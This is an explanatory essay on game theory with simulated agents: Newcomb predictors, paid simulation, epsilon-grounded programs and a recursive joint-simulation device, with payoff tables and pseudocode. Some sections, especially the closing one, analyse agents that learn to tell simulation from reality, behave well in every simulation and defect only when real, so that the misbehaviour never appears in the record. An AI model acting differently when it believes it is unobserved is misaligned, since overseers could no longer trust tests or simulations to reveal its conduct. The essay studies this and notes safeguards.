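Both are right about the predictor they have in mind. If the predictor bases its forecast on past choices, one-boxing pays off only in later rounds, and an impatient agent is right to refuse it. If the forecast is based on the agent's code, a one-boxer gets the million in the same round, so the discount rate doesn't affect which policy earns more. The predictor in Kosoy's own proposal simulates the current round, so a steep discount affects only whether the agent will spend time learning.

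### Paying to simulate

So far, simulating has lowered the agent's payoff only through its effect on the forecast. Before their work on joint simulation, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied simulation with a direct cost in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). In their model, one player can pay a cost c to learn what the other will do, and then makes the best response. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated.

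In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble keeps all $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, and Alice doesn't hire the assistant. Bobble then shares some of the source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars.

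| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In equilibrium, Alice can't always simulate, because Bobble would then always cooperate and she would be wasting $7,000. She can't always trust either, because Bobble would then defect. Each player has to randomize between two actions so that the other does equally well with either of theirs. If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting instead of simulating saves Alice $7,000 but loses her $100,000 × d on average, so d must be 0.07. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, whether Alice trusts or simulates. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 if she trusts and nothing if she simulates, so she must trust one time in six and simulate the other five. Alice then averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

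If the price drops to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent, but Bobble then defects only 1 percent of the time. Above $20,000, simulating isn't worth the price. The old equilibrium also remains possible when simulation is available. If Bobble defects at least 72 percent of the time, a $7,000 simulation isn't worth buying, and Alice walks away without checking.

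In some games, lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if that player could visibly commit to an action first. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every such game, subject to a technical condition on ties, a low enough c creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

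In other games, simulation can hurt one player or both. In a zero-sum game, it never hurts the simulator and never helps the player being simulated. In the following game, it hurts the simulator and helps the player being simulated. The row player can simulate, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player answers with Down and gets 2. If the row player is likely enough to simulate, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with Up, which gives the row player only 1. This happens even if simulation is free and voluntary. The ability to simulate hurts the agent in the number game in the same way. The row player would get 2 again if they could visibly give up the ability to simulate, but privately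 choosing not to simulate doesn't help, because the column player can't see that choice.

Simulation can leave both players worse off when cooperation depends on a secret. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners who each stand to gain 100. The second partner protects the profits with a four-letter password. If the first partner can easily simulate the second's choice of password, he will steal the money, so the second refuses to go into business. In some other games, the players benefit from simulation only if it takes some resources, but not too many.

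These results assume that the simulation is perfect, down to the other player's random choices, and that only one side can simulate. Alice also has to trust that Bobble will run the code it showed her.

### Whether training rewards the extra computation

In Newcomb's problem, an agent gains nothing directly from simulating the predictor, because taking both boxes pays more whatever the prediction is. Even a small charge for computing time would therefore give the agent a reason not to run the simulation, but it would still take both boxes. In the number game, simulation is useful because the best number to write depends on what the other player has written.

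Training rewards an agent for leaving the computation unused only if the forecast depends on whether the agent uses it. The agent can detect this dependence only if the forecast also responds to its experiments. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which the forecast doesn't respond to experiments. An agent gets a small reward for choosing 10 over 5 and a much larger one if the predictor expects it to choose 5. The predictor can't foresee the agent's random exploration, so the agent learns to take 10 and loses the larger reward, just as a learner facing an independent forecast gradually learns to two-box. Garrabrant notes that exploratory actions can also differ from deliberate ones in running time and predictability.

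An agent that normally inspects its predictor would have the same difficulty. When it skips the inspection as an experiment, the predictor still expects it to inspect and leaves the box empty, so skipping seems to bring no benefit. Bell and colleagues' result on ratifiable policies implies that a value-based learner that keeps exploring can't settle on one-boxing in that case, whether or not it inspects.

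A designer can fix this by giving the predictor the agent's random numbers and having it rerun the actual rollout, including any programs the agent calls, under a limit on computation. If the simulation doesn't finish, the box stays empty. The agent then gets at most $1,000 in every rollout where it runs the predictor and $1,000,000 in every rollout where it quickly takes one box. An ordinary learning rule can learn from a difference that large.

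The predictor can check a random share of the rollouts and fill the box in the rest. The threshold for one-boxing is then the same 0.001 as with shared exploration noise, so checking one rollout in a hundred is more than enough, though a learner will need more rollouts to notice the difference.

A limit on total computation also trains the agent to think less about everything else, including problems where more thought would help. The designer can avoid this by giving the predictor as much computation as the agent's ordinary reasoning requires, and leaving the box empty only when the agent runs the predictor's code.

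## Simulation that stops at random: the epsilon-grounded program

A depth limit has a last level, and an agent that knows where it is can exploit it. A program can do without a last level if it decides at random, every time it runs, whether to simulate at all. For the prisoner's dilemma, such a program takes two lines:

```
grounded(opponent):
    with probability epsilon: return "cooperate"     # default answer
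    otherwise: return opponent(grounded)
```

With a small probability epsilon (ε), such as 0.01, the epsilon-grounded program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

The idea came up in forum threads about prisoner's dilemma contests before anyone published it. One commenter suggested that a program that ran its opponent's code could avoid getting stuck against a copy of itself by cooperating 1 percent of the time, which would end the loop after 100 iterations on average. Before the 2013 tournament, a participant posted code for the same program under the name MimicBot and noted that cooperating was the best response to it as long as epsilon was below one half. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) then compared the program with tit for tat and extended the method to other two-player games.

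### Why it halts

When two grounded programs simulate each other, each call either stops or makes exactly one further call. The calls draw their random numbers independently, so the probability that the chain is still going after n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, although an endless chain is conceivable.

Let L be the average number of calls in a chain. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same average length:

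L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, so L = 1/ε

At ε = 0.01, the average chain has 100 calls. Each of the two programs in a match starts its own chain to choose an action, so a match averages about 200 calls. About 37 percent of chains exceed 100 calls, and about one in 23,000 exceeds 1,000.

The two programs don't have to use the same epsilon. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows one of them to be zero. The plain copying program, which loops forever against itself, therefore halts against a grounded one. The chain of simulations is then about twice as long, because only every second call can end it.

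The argument depends on each run starting at most one simulation. Suppose each program runs the other twice, to check whether the other's action is random. If h is the probability that a call finishes, then h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because both simulations have to finish. The relevant solution is the smaller one, ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.01, about 99 percent of calls never return. Cooper and colleagues point out the same difficulty in games with three players, where each program has two others to simulate.

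### Tit for tat in a single round

The chain of calls resembles a repeated game if we read it from the inside out. The innermost call cooperates by default, as tit for tat does in its first round. The call around it copies that move, as tit for tat does in its second round, and so on until the outermost call returns the action the program actually plays. The earlier rounds happen only in simulation, and their number is random.

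Oesterheld's general construction lets the designer replace tit for tat's first move and its response to the opponent's last move with any others. The chosen first move becomes the default answer, and the program applies the chosen response to the result of its simulation. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, for example, the response could be slightly more cooperative than the opponent's move, so that the two sides gradually move towards a better outcome.

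Many familiar strategies don't fit. A "grim trigger" player defects forever after a single defection, so it has to remember the whole game. A "win-stay, lose-switch" player repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it has to know that move. A program could recover this information by running more simulations, but its calls could multiply without end.

Even in a two-player game, a program that sees only one move cannot sustain some good outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game in which the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it. Sending doubles the money, and the second player then returns either $2 or $4 of the $6. Suppose the first player always sends, and the second returns each amount about half the time. A grounded program playing first would sometimes simulate a return of $2 and sometimes $4, so to always send, it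 would have to send in both cases. But then the second player could return $2 every time and lose nothing. To sustain the original outcome, the program must be able to look further back and detect when the second player returns $2 too often.

Like tit for tat, the strategy it comes from, the grounded program can be exploited. Against an unconditional defector, it cooperates with probability ε, so the defector averages 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε dollars and the grounded program averages 1 − ε. The gap is 4ε, or four cents at ε = 0.01. In a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, tit for tat falls $4 behind an unconditional defector in the first round and no further behind after that. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the gap is again 4ε per round. As Oesterheld explained to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a strategy and the program built from it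 are in general equally exploitable, in the sense of how much more an opponent can earn than they do.

### When cooperating pays

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p, and that its simulated run and its real run are independent. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The opponent gets $3 whenever the grounded program cooperates and another $1 whenever it defects itself, so on average it earns

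3[ε + (1 − ε)p] + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

The coefficient of p is positive when ε is below 2/3, so the opponent earns more as p increases and does best by always cooperating.

| ε | Average calls in a chain | Opponent always defects | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | $1.03 | $3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $1.30 | $3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $2.50 | $3 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | $3.00 | $3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | $3.70 | $3 |

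Two grounded programs always cooperate with each other, because every chain of simulations ends in cooperation and every call copies it. Each player earns $3, and neither can get more by submitting a different program. Oesterheld states this result for any two epsilons up to 2/3, as long as at least one is above zero. MimicBot's limit was one half because the 2013 contest used different payoffs.

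The ranked mimics from that contest lead to the same threshold. The grounded program behaves like a mimic that draws its rank at random, with each rank 1 − ε times as likely as the one below it. Defecting against a known rank gains nothing as long as 1 − ε is at least 1/3, so ε can be at most 2/3.

The program responds only slightly to a small departure from cooperation. If an opponent cooperates 95 percent of the time, a grounded program with ε = 0.01 cooperates 95.05 percent of the time. The program that compares source code would defect every time against the same opponent.

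All this requires the program to give the opponent an exact copy of itself, so that the opponent faces the same input in simulation as in the match. In 2013, one participant advised MimicBot's author to make the program go through two simulations before it could stop at random. An unconditional defector would then get exactly $1, since the submitted program would never use the default. But the submitted program would differ from its simulated versions. An opponent that reads the code could cooperate with the simulated versions, defect against the submitted one, and get $4 every time. An opponent that can inspect the call stack, the computer's record of which program called which, could do the same to the ordinary grounded program.

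### A grounded predictor for Newcomb's problem

A Newcomb predictor can stop at random in the same way. With probability ε, it predicts one-boxing without simulating the agent, and so fills the box.

```
predictor():
    with probability epsilon: return "one box"       # default: full
    otherwise: return policy("two boxes on the table")
```

The environment fills the box and pays out as before. Every call to the predictor or the policy makes random draws independent of those in every other call. Let ε be 0.01.

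An agent that always takes only the opaque box finds it full every time, because the default and the simulation both forecast one-boxing, so it earns $1,000,000. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the opaque box full only when the predictor uses the default, which happens with probability 0.01, so it averages 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Now consider the contrary agent, which runs the predictor afresh and does the opposite of what it forecasts.

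Let f be the probability that a call to the predictor returns "one box". This happens by default with probability ε. Otherwise the predictor runs the policy, which takes one box if its own call to the predictor returns "both boxes". That has probability 1 − f, so

f = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − f)

Collecting the terms in f gives f(2 − ε) = 1, so f = 1/(2 − ε), which is about 0.5025. The box is full with this probability. The agent's own call to the predictor returns "one box" with the same probability, and the agent then takes both boxes. Because the two calls are independent, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

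| Opaque box | Agent takes | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Both | 0.2525 | $1,001,000 |
| Full | One | 0.2500 | $1,000,000 |
| Empty | Both | 0.2500 | $1,000 |
| Empty | One | 0.2475 | $0 |

The average is about $503,000, roughly half of what a simple one-boxer earns. With a fixed depth limit, the same agent earned either $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on whether the limit was even or odd. Random stopping averages over even and odd depths, so the result no longer depends on an arbitrary limit. The agent does no better by inspecting the predictor, because a fresh call to the predictor gives it no information about the random draws that determined what is in its own box.

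For an agent that ignores the predictor and one-boxes with probability p, the average payoff rises by 1,000,000(1 − ε) − 1,000 dollars as p goes from 0 to 1. The increase is $989,000 at ε = 0.01 and stays positive until ε reaches 0.999.

These are policy-level incentives, and an update that holds the forecast fixed may not move the policy in the direction they favor. An ordinary policy-gradient learner would drift towards two-boxing here, as it does with an independent stored rollout. People who submit programs to a contest can compare whole programs, so the policy-level incentive applies to them directly.

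### Choosing the default answer

The designer could make the default an empty box. At ε = 0.01, the average payoffs are then:

| Policy | Default "full" | Default "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always takes both | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Does what its own forecast says | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Does the opposite | about $503,000 | about $498,000 |

The default doesn't change the incentive for agents that ignore the predictor. One-boxing pays $989,000 more than two-boxing in both columns. But for an agent that follows the predictor's forecast, the default determines the outcome, however small epsilon is. With an empty default, f = (1 − ε)f, and the only solution is f = 0. Making epsilon smaller only lengthens the chain of simulations before it reaches the default.

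In the prisoner's dilemma, a default of "defect" would protect the program from unconditional defectors, who would get exactly $1. An unconditional cooperator would earn 3(1 − ε) dollars, or $2.97, so opponents would have the same incentive to cooperate as before. But two programs with this default always defect against each other and earn $1 each. This isn't an equilibrium, since either player could earn $2.97 by submitting a program that always cooperates.

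When one program defaults to cooperating and the other to defecting, each chain of simulations ends with whichever default comes up first. If both use ε = 0.01, each cooperates about half the time and earns about $2. People who write grounded programs separately therefore need to agree on the default, but not on the code or on ε. "Cooperate" is the natural choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game with several ways to divide the gains, each player may prefer a different default.

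### Recognising a default answer

An agent may be able to tell when the predictor has used its default, for example because a default takes almost no time while a simulation takes as long as running the policy. If the agent knows that the predictor used the default, it knows that no simulation of it influenced the box's contents, so it can take both boxes without losing anything.

Suppose the agent takes both boxes when it detects a default and one box otherwise. The predictor's copy detects no default, so it takes one box, and the opaque box is always full. The agent gets an extra $1,000 in 1 percent of rollouts, which raises its average from $1,000,000 to $1,000,010.

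Ten dollars is very little, but the agent learns to watch for evidence that it isn't a copy and may find better evidence than this. An agent that could always tell whether it was a copy would get $1,001,000 every time. The simplest safeguard is to make the environment take the same time in both cases and to hide any record of what the predictor did.

Another safeguard is to show the copy a false sign of a default with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, an agent that acts on the sign also takes both boxes in 1 percent of its simulations. The opaque box is full with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9901, and the agent averages $990,110. Acting on the sign now costs it $9,890.

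The prisoner's dilemma has this second safeguard built in. Suppose an opponent can predict when a grounded program is about to use its default, and defects only then. Inside a simulation, the opponent also defects when the program it faces there is about to use its default, and the outer program copies that defection. The opponent gains $1 in 1 percent of matches and loses $3 in nearly another 1 percent, so it averages about $2.98 instead of $3.

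Without such foresight, running the grounded program beforehand doesn't help, because the match uses a new random draw. If the program returns "cooperate" at once, that run probably used the default, but the program may not use it in the match.

### The cost of a small epsilon

A smaller epsilon makes the program less exploitable but lengthens its chains of simulations. In Newcomb's problem, the designer can use a fairly large epsilon. The second column below gives the average number of times the predictor runs the policy for one forecast when the policy calls the predictor once per decision.

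| ε | Policy runs per forecast | Always takes one box | Always takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 | $1,000,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |

If one run of the policy takes a minute, reducing epsilon from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average time for a forecast from nine minutes to more than an hour and a half. The reduction brings little benefit, because at 0.1 one-boxing is already worth $899,000 more than two-boxing. An agent that never consults the predictor avoids nearly all of this delay, because forecasting its choice takes at most one run.

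Long chains cause more trouble when the other side has a time limit. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if the time runs out. Against a grounded program, BudgetBot cooperates only if the chain ends in time. If each call takes a millisecond, about 1,000 calls fit into the second, and half of them are to the grounded program. The chance that none of those 500 calls stops is 0.7 percent at ε = 0.01 and 61 percent at ε = 0.001. A designer who lowers epsilon to deter defectors could therefore lose most of the cooperation with programs like BudgetBot.

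Filan objected that the long exchange seems wasteful, because the two programs go back and forth without learning anything new. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but replied that a program needn't carry out the calls one by one. If it can recognise that its opponent is also a grounded program, it can draw the depth of the chain directly from the right distribution and then apply the responses in order:

```
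depth = 0
while random() >= epsilon: depth = depth + 1
answer = default
repeat depth times: answer = response(answer)
```

(When the two programs differ, their defaults and responses alternate.) This loop needs no nested calls and hardly any memory. For two programs that play tit for tat, even the loop is unnecessary. The default is "cooperate" and the response returns its input unchanged, so the answer is "cooperate" at every depth. For the contrary agent in Newcomb's problem, the answer depends only on whether the depth is even or odd. Oesterheld compared the method to a compiler, which recognises certain patterns in code and replaces them with faster equivalents.

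The shortcut works only if the program can analyze its opponent's code well enough. It wouldn't help against a large neural network, where the program would have to run the actual calls. But simulation gives the grounded program its biggest advantage over other methods against such opponents.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid nested simulation. Its first program runs the opponent once against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. The grounded program passes this test in two nested calls. But an opponent can check whether the program it faces examines other programs. It can then cooperate with the test program, which doesn't, and defect in the real match. The post concludes that an opponent can always detect a test that uses a naive strategy.

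The second attempt edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the match with the answer "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited program could still defect. A grounded program passes, since both of its lines now return "cooperate". But when the second attempt plays a copy of itself, it finds no simulation to replace and can't determine what the rest of the code will do, so both defect. The grounded program has neither problem, because it simulates the opponent playing against it.

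### Programs that always cooperate

A grounded program cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets $3 when it could have had $4 by defecting. Filan called this "pretty sad". He argued that many things in an agent's surroundings aren't strategic. His example was a water bottle, which doesn't respond to what anyone does, so an agent gains nothing by cooperating with it. He added that people do submit naive programs to real contests, and that a good program should take advantage of them.

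Oesterheld wasn't sure this is a fault. A program that always cooperates may be part of a larger strategy. Suppose a player picks at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. An opponent that defects against the first program gains $1 if the player picked that program, but loses the second program's cooperation if the player picked the second.

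This came up in practice before the 2013 contest, when one participant announced an entry that would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with an unconditional cooperator. The organiser's sample program applied the same test.

Even so, Oesterheld agreed that in most contests, a program should mostly try to exploit such opponents. He guessed that around 30 percent of entries might fundamentally not work, and that very few would use a scheme like his list. The right choice depends on who wrote the opponent, since an unconditional cooperator is probably what it seems if a beginner wrote it, but suspicious if it came from an expert on program games.

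Tit for tat has the same habit in repeated games, and few people consider it a flaw. A tit-for-tat player can defect once in, say, round 20 and see whether the opponent reacts. A program that acts only once can't experiment like this, so it has to work out what the opponent would do if it defected. Simulation alone doesn't settle what "if it defected" means. The program could run the opponent against an unconditional defector, but the opponent might respond differently to that simpler program.

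The program PrudentBot uses a test of this kind. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. The grounded program can fail the second condition because its default makes it cooperate with defectors with probability ε. In Oesterheld's version, PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect with at least some chosen probability. Against a grounded program with an ε of 0.01, PrudentBot cooperates if this threshold is 99 percent or less, and each program gets $3. If the threshold is 99.5 percent, PrudentBot defects and averages $1.03, while the grounded program averages $0.99.

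A program that tests by simulation can reduce this risk by repeating the test. HonoreDB's entry in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* ran its opponent twice against a disguised unconditional defector, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise acted as a mimic. A grounded program with ε = 0.01 would fail one such test 1 percent of the time, but both only once in 10,000 matches. The extra simulations take little compute because an unconditional defector makes no further calls.

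With the standard payoffs, defecting against an unconditional cooperator gains $1. Defecting against a program that would have cooperated in return loses $2, because both then defect. A test for unconditional cooperators is therefore worth adding only if it correctly identifies more than two of them for every conditional cooperator it misidentifies.

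## A joint simulation device that sometimes refuses to run

An epsilon-grounded program runs its own simulations and responds only to its opponent's last simulated move. Kovarik and colleagues study a device that simulates all the agents together and shows everyone the full record. A single joint simulation doesn't produce cooperation, because agents that have watched one know they are real. In the recursive version, the simulated agents have the same device. They also watch a simulation before acting, as do the agents inside that simulation. To end the chain, the device refuses each attempt to simulate with a small fixed probability r, such as 1 percent.

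```
run(agent1, agent2):
    with probability r: record = []              # the device refuses
    otherwise: record = run(agent1, agent2)      # a nested simulation
    actions = (agent1(record), agent2(record))
    return record + [actions]

play(agent1, agent2):
    record = run(agent1, agent2)
    pay out according to the last pair of actions in record
```

The last pair of actions belongs to the real agents, and only these actions affect the payoffs. Here is a prisoner's dilemma with two nested simulations, where C means cooperate and D means defect:

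```
real level: device runs simulation 1
  simulation 1: device runs simulation 2
    simulation 2: device refuses
    simulation 2: agents see []                 and play (C, C)
  simulation 1: agents see [(C, C)]             and play (C, D)
real level: agents see [(C, C), (C, D)]         and play (D, D)
```

The innermost agents act first, with no simulation to watch. In simulation 1 the second agent defects, which earns it nothing directly. The real agents respond by defecting, so each gets $1.

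A chain has 1/r levels on average, counting the real one, and each level runs both agents once. At r = 0.01 that is about 200 agent runs, the same number that two grounded programs need when epsilon is 0.01.

### A repeated game played from the inside out

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts 1 − r times as much as the round before. Any set of strategies earns the same average payoffs in both, so the two games have the same equilibria.

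The proof starts at the innermost level of the chain and works outward. The innermost agents act with an empty record, like players in the first round of a repeated game. The agents one level up have seen one round, and the real agents act last, after seeing all the earlier rounds. The device is therefore equivalent to a repeated game that stops after each round with probability r and in which only the last round's payoffs count.

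The second step compares the weights of the rounds. Round k is the last one if the game continues k − 1 times and then stops, which has probability r(1 − r)^(k−1). In the discounted game, with weights scaled to add up to 1, round k has the same weight. The averages therefore match, although a single run of the device counts the payoff from only one round, so its result varies more.

The "folk theorem" for repeated games therefore also applies to the device. If r is small enough, the agents can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each agent more than the others could hold it down to. This works even with three or more players because they all share one simulation, whereas grounded programs' calls multiply. Cooper and colleagues study programs that achieve something similar without a central device.

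### When cooperation is stable

Because the device supplies the whole record, its agents can use grim trigger, which grounded programs can't. If both agents use it, each cooperates until the record shows a defection and defects at every level after that.

With the standard payoffs, two such agents always cooperate and get $3 each. An agent that always defects gets $4 if the device refuses immediately. Otherwise the real opponent has seen a defection, and both get $1. The defector averages

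4r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 3r

This is at most $3 when r is at most 2/3, so cooperation is stable up to that refusal probability. The formula and threshold are the same as for a defector facing a grounded program.

The threat to defect is credible because an agent that sees a defection expects the other agent to defect at this level and every level above, so it can't do better by cooperating. For the same reason, mutual defection from the start is also an equilibrium, and the device doesn't rule it out.

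### An agent that may be a simulation

An agent can know exactly how the device works without knowing which level it is on. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in a known world self-locating beliefs. A commenter on the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* gives the example of someone who knows from family lore that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

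Suppose an agent has watched five nested simulations in which everyone cooperated. Each attempt to run the device succeeds or fails independently, so the five levels below give no information about how many are above. The probability of exactly n levels above is r(1 − r)ⁿ, so the agent is real (n = 0) with probability r. If r = 0.01, the agent should be 99 percent confident that it is simulated.

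If the agent is real, defecting gains it $1. If it is simulated, its defection makes every agent above it defect, and its real counterpart gets $1 instead of $3. On average, defecting changes the payoff by

r × 1 − (1 − r) × 2 = 3r − 2

This is negative when r is below 2/3, the same threshold as before. Waiting for a longer record doesn't help, because the odds of being real are the same at every level.

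Philosophers disagree about self-locating beliefs mainly when someone faces the same decision more than once with the same evidence. Here the agent at each level of a chain sees a different number of simulations, so most theories give the same probability, r. The argument also needs only ordinary causal reasoning, since a simulated action influences what the agents above it do.

It does require the simulated agent to care about the real agents' payoffs rather than its own experience. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with a case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which threatening a simulated copy of "Dr. Evil" with torture makes him cooperate. Such a threat would not work on an agent that cares only about the real world.

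### A causal argument for one-boxing

The same uncertainty can give a causal reasoner grounds to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Normally, such a reasoner takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already inside. But Aaronson argued that if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the agent can't know that it isn't the copy, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. He repeated this argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013).

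Let s be the agent's probability that it is the copy. One-boxing then adds $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy and costs $1,000 if it is real, so its average advantage is

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

At s = 0.5 this is $499,500. It is positive whenever s is above about 0.001, so even a slight suspicion is enough. The copy must also want the real agent to be rich. Aaronson assumed this, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* calls it a possible failure point.

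The main objection is that a predictor needn't simulate anyone. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts the argument when the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts, provided that the simulation would be conscious in the same way as the chooser. He argues that only such a simulation could predict choices almost perfectly. But a predictor could predict well enough to create the puzzle by using statistics on how different categories of people choose, and against that predictor he recommends taking both boxes.

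Neal supports this with an "impersonal" version. Suppose either 70 percent or 30 percent of people one-box, and you don't know which. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone in the first case and for nobody in the second. If both cases seem equally likely and you consider yourself typical, your decision to one-box raises your probability that the box is full from 50 to 70 percent. But the predictor made a single forecast for the whole population, and your choice has no effect on it, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way.

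This objection shows that the simulation argument does not apply to every predictor. In a training environment, a designer can check the code to see whether the argument applies. But even a statistical predictor can respond to the policy if most members of the category run the same trained network, because training then changes all of those members.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does, whether or not that thing is a simulation. The paper extends this idea to many predictors, but requires the prediction to vary continuously with the policy. A predictor that fills the box only if the policy's probability of one-boxing is at least one half would violate this condition.

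The paper also considers a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. The predictor flips a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random, and on tails, it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box according to the copy's choice. There are two main ways to set s. "Halfing" keeps the coin at even odds and divides the tails half equally between the copy and the real agent, so s is 1/4. "Thirding" gives equal weight to the three positions the agent could be in (real after heads, real after tails, or the copy), so s is 1/3.

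With the usual amounts, both favor one-boxing. If the visible box holds $400,000, they disagree:

| Way of comparing | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| Average payoff of the whole policy | +$100,000 |
| Causal reasoning with thirding | +$66,667 |
| Causal reasoning with halfing | −$50,000 |

Thirding gives the same recommendation as comparing whole policies. More generally, when predictions depend on the agent only through exact copies, the best policy is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner who uses thirding.

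Worse policies can be ratifiable too. Suppose the predictor runs three copies of the agent with independent random draws and predicts whatever the majority chooses. If the agent expects the other copies to take both boxes, one-boxing can't change the majority, so it also takes both boxes and earns $1,000. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because a single copy could take both boxes without changing the prediction. The best policy takes both boxes about once in 6,000 choices. Neal likewise finds that choosing at random can be best when a predictor combines several unreliable simulations.

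### Consent and extortion

The joint device works only if every player delegates its decision to an agent that the device can simulate. Kovarik and colleagues therefore expect players to use it only when all of them agree, and to agree only if each expects to gain. If the simulated agents also had to consent before each further simulation, the dispute over self-locating beliefs would return, because they would have to choose whether to consent before seeing any record. At r = 0.01, such an agent would put its probability of being real at 1 percent if it used thirding and about 4.7 percent if it used halfing.

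Consent gives little protection against an unfair deal. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of an agent that demands to defect while the other agent cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. Otherwise both cooperate, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection.

At r = 0.01, the number of simulations is divisible by 10 in about 10.5 percent of runs, counting zero. The extorted agent averages about $2.69 and the other about $3.10. If the extorted agent refused a concession, it would get only $1, so it does better to comply. It would also get $1 without the device, so it would agree to use the device on these terms.

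When r is small, one agent can go much further and demand concessions at almost two thirds of the levels, which leaves the other with just over $1 and gives the first nearly $3.67. This arrangement and fair cooperation are both equilibria, so the agents, or whoever sets up the device, need some other way to settle the terms.

### Making the simulation look real

Some people object that an agent could always recognise a simulation because it would lack real consciousness. Kovarik and colleagues reply that a computer program receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a designer can in principle make that stream identical in a simulation and in reality.

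In practice, how hard it is to build a convincing simulation depends on how much contact the agent has with the world. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors, Alice and Bob, who each want to give more to a charity if the other does. Each gives a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount up to $100,000. If Cecile's computer is secure, the programs cannot distinguish a real run from a simulated one. But if the programs had to send the money from their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

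An agent can have reason to defect without being certain that it is real. If it notices something x times as likely to appear in reality as in a simulation, its odds of being real rise by a factor of x. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains $1 if the agent is real and loses $2 if it isn't, so defecting is worthwhile when x exceeds 2(1 − r)/r, where r is the agent's prior probability of being real.

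| Refusal probability r | Average number of levels | x needed to justify defecting | Chance that the real agents see no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 98% |

A low refusal probability protects cooperation against weak signs that the situation is real and not simulated. But it makes chains longer, and under grim trigger one accidental defection anywhere in the chain ends cooperation for good. The last column assumes that each agent defects by mistake 1 percent of the time.

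Agents could instead punish a defection for only one level and then resume cooperating, which would make a mistake much less damaging. But at r = 0.01, a sign only about twice as likely in reality as in a simulation would justify defecting, because most simulated agents are too deep for a one-level punishment to affect the real payoffs.

### Training an agent to look for signs

Training with such a device rewards an agent for learning to recognise the real level. Suppose an agent recognises it in a fraction *a* of runs and never mistakes a simulation for it. If the agent defects only in those runs, it averages 3 + *a* dollars against an opponent that can't tell the difference. If both agents have this skill and recognise the real level independently of each other, each averages 3 − 2*a* dollars. At *a* = 0.5, an agent gets $3.50 if only it has the skill and $2 if both do. Learning the skill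 is another prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that learns it gains *a* dollars and costs the other 3*a* dollars.

Unlike the agent that freezes when its history looks wrong, this agent behaves well in every simulation, so the problem never appears in the record. The designer would have to compare the agent's real actions with its simulated ones to detect it.

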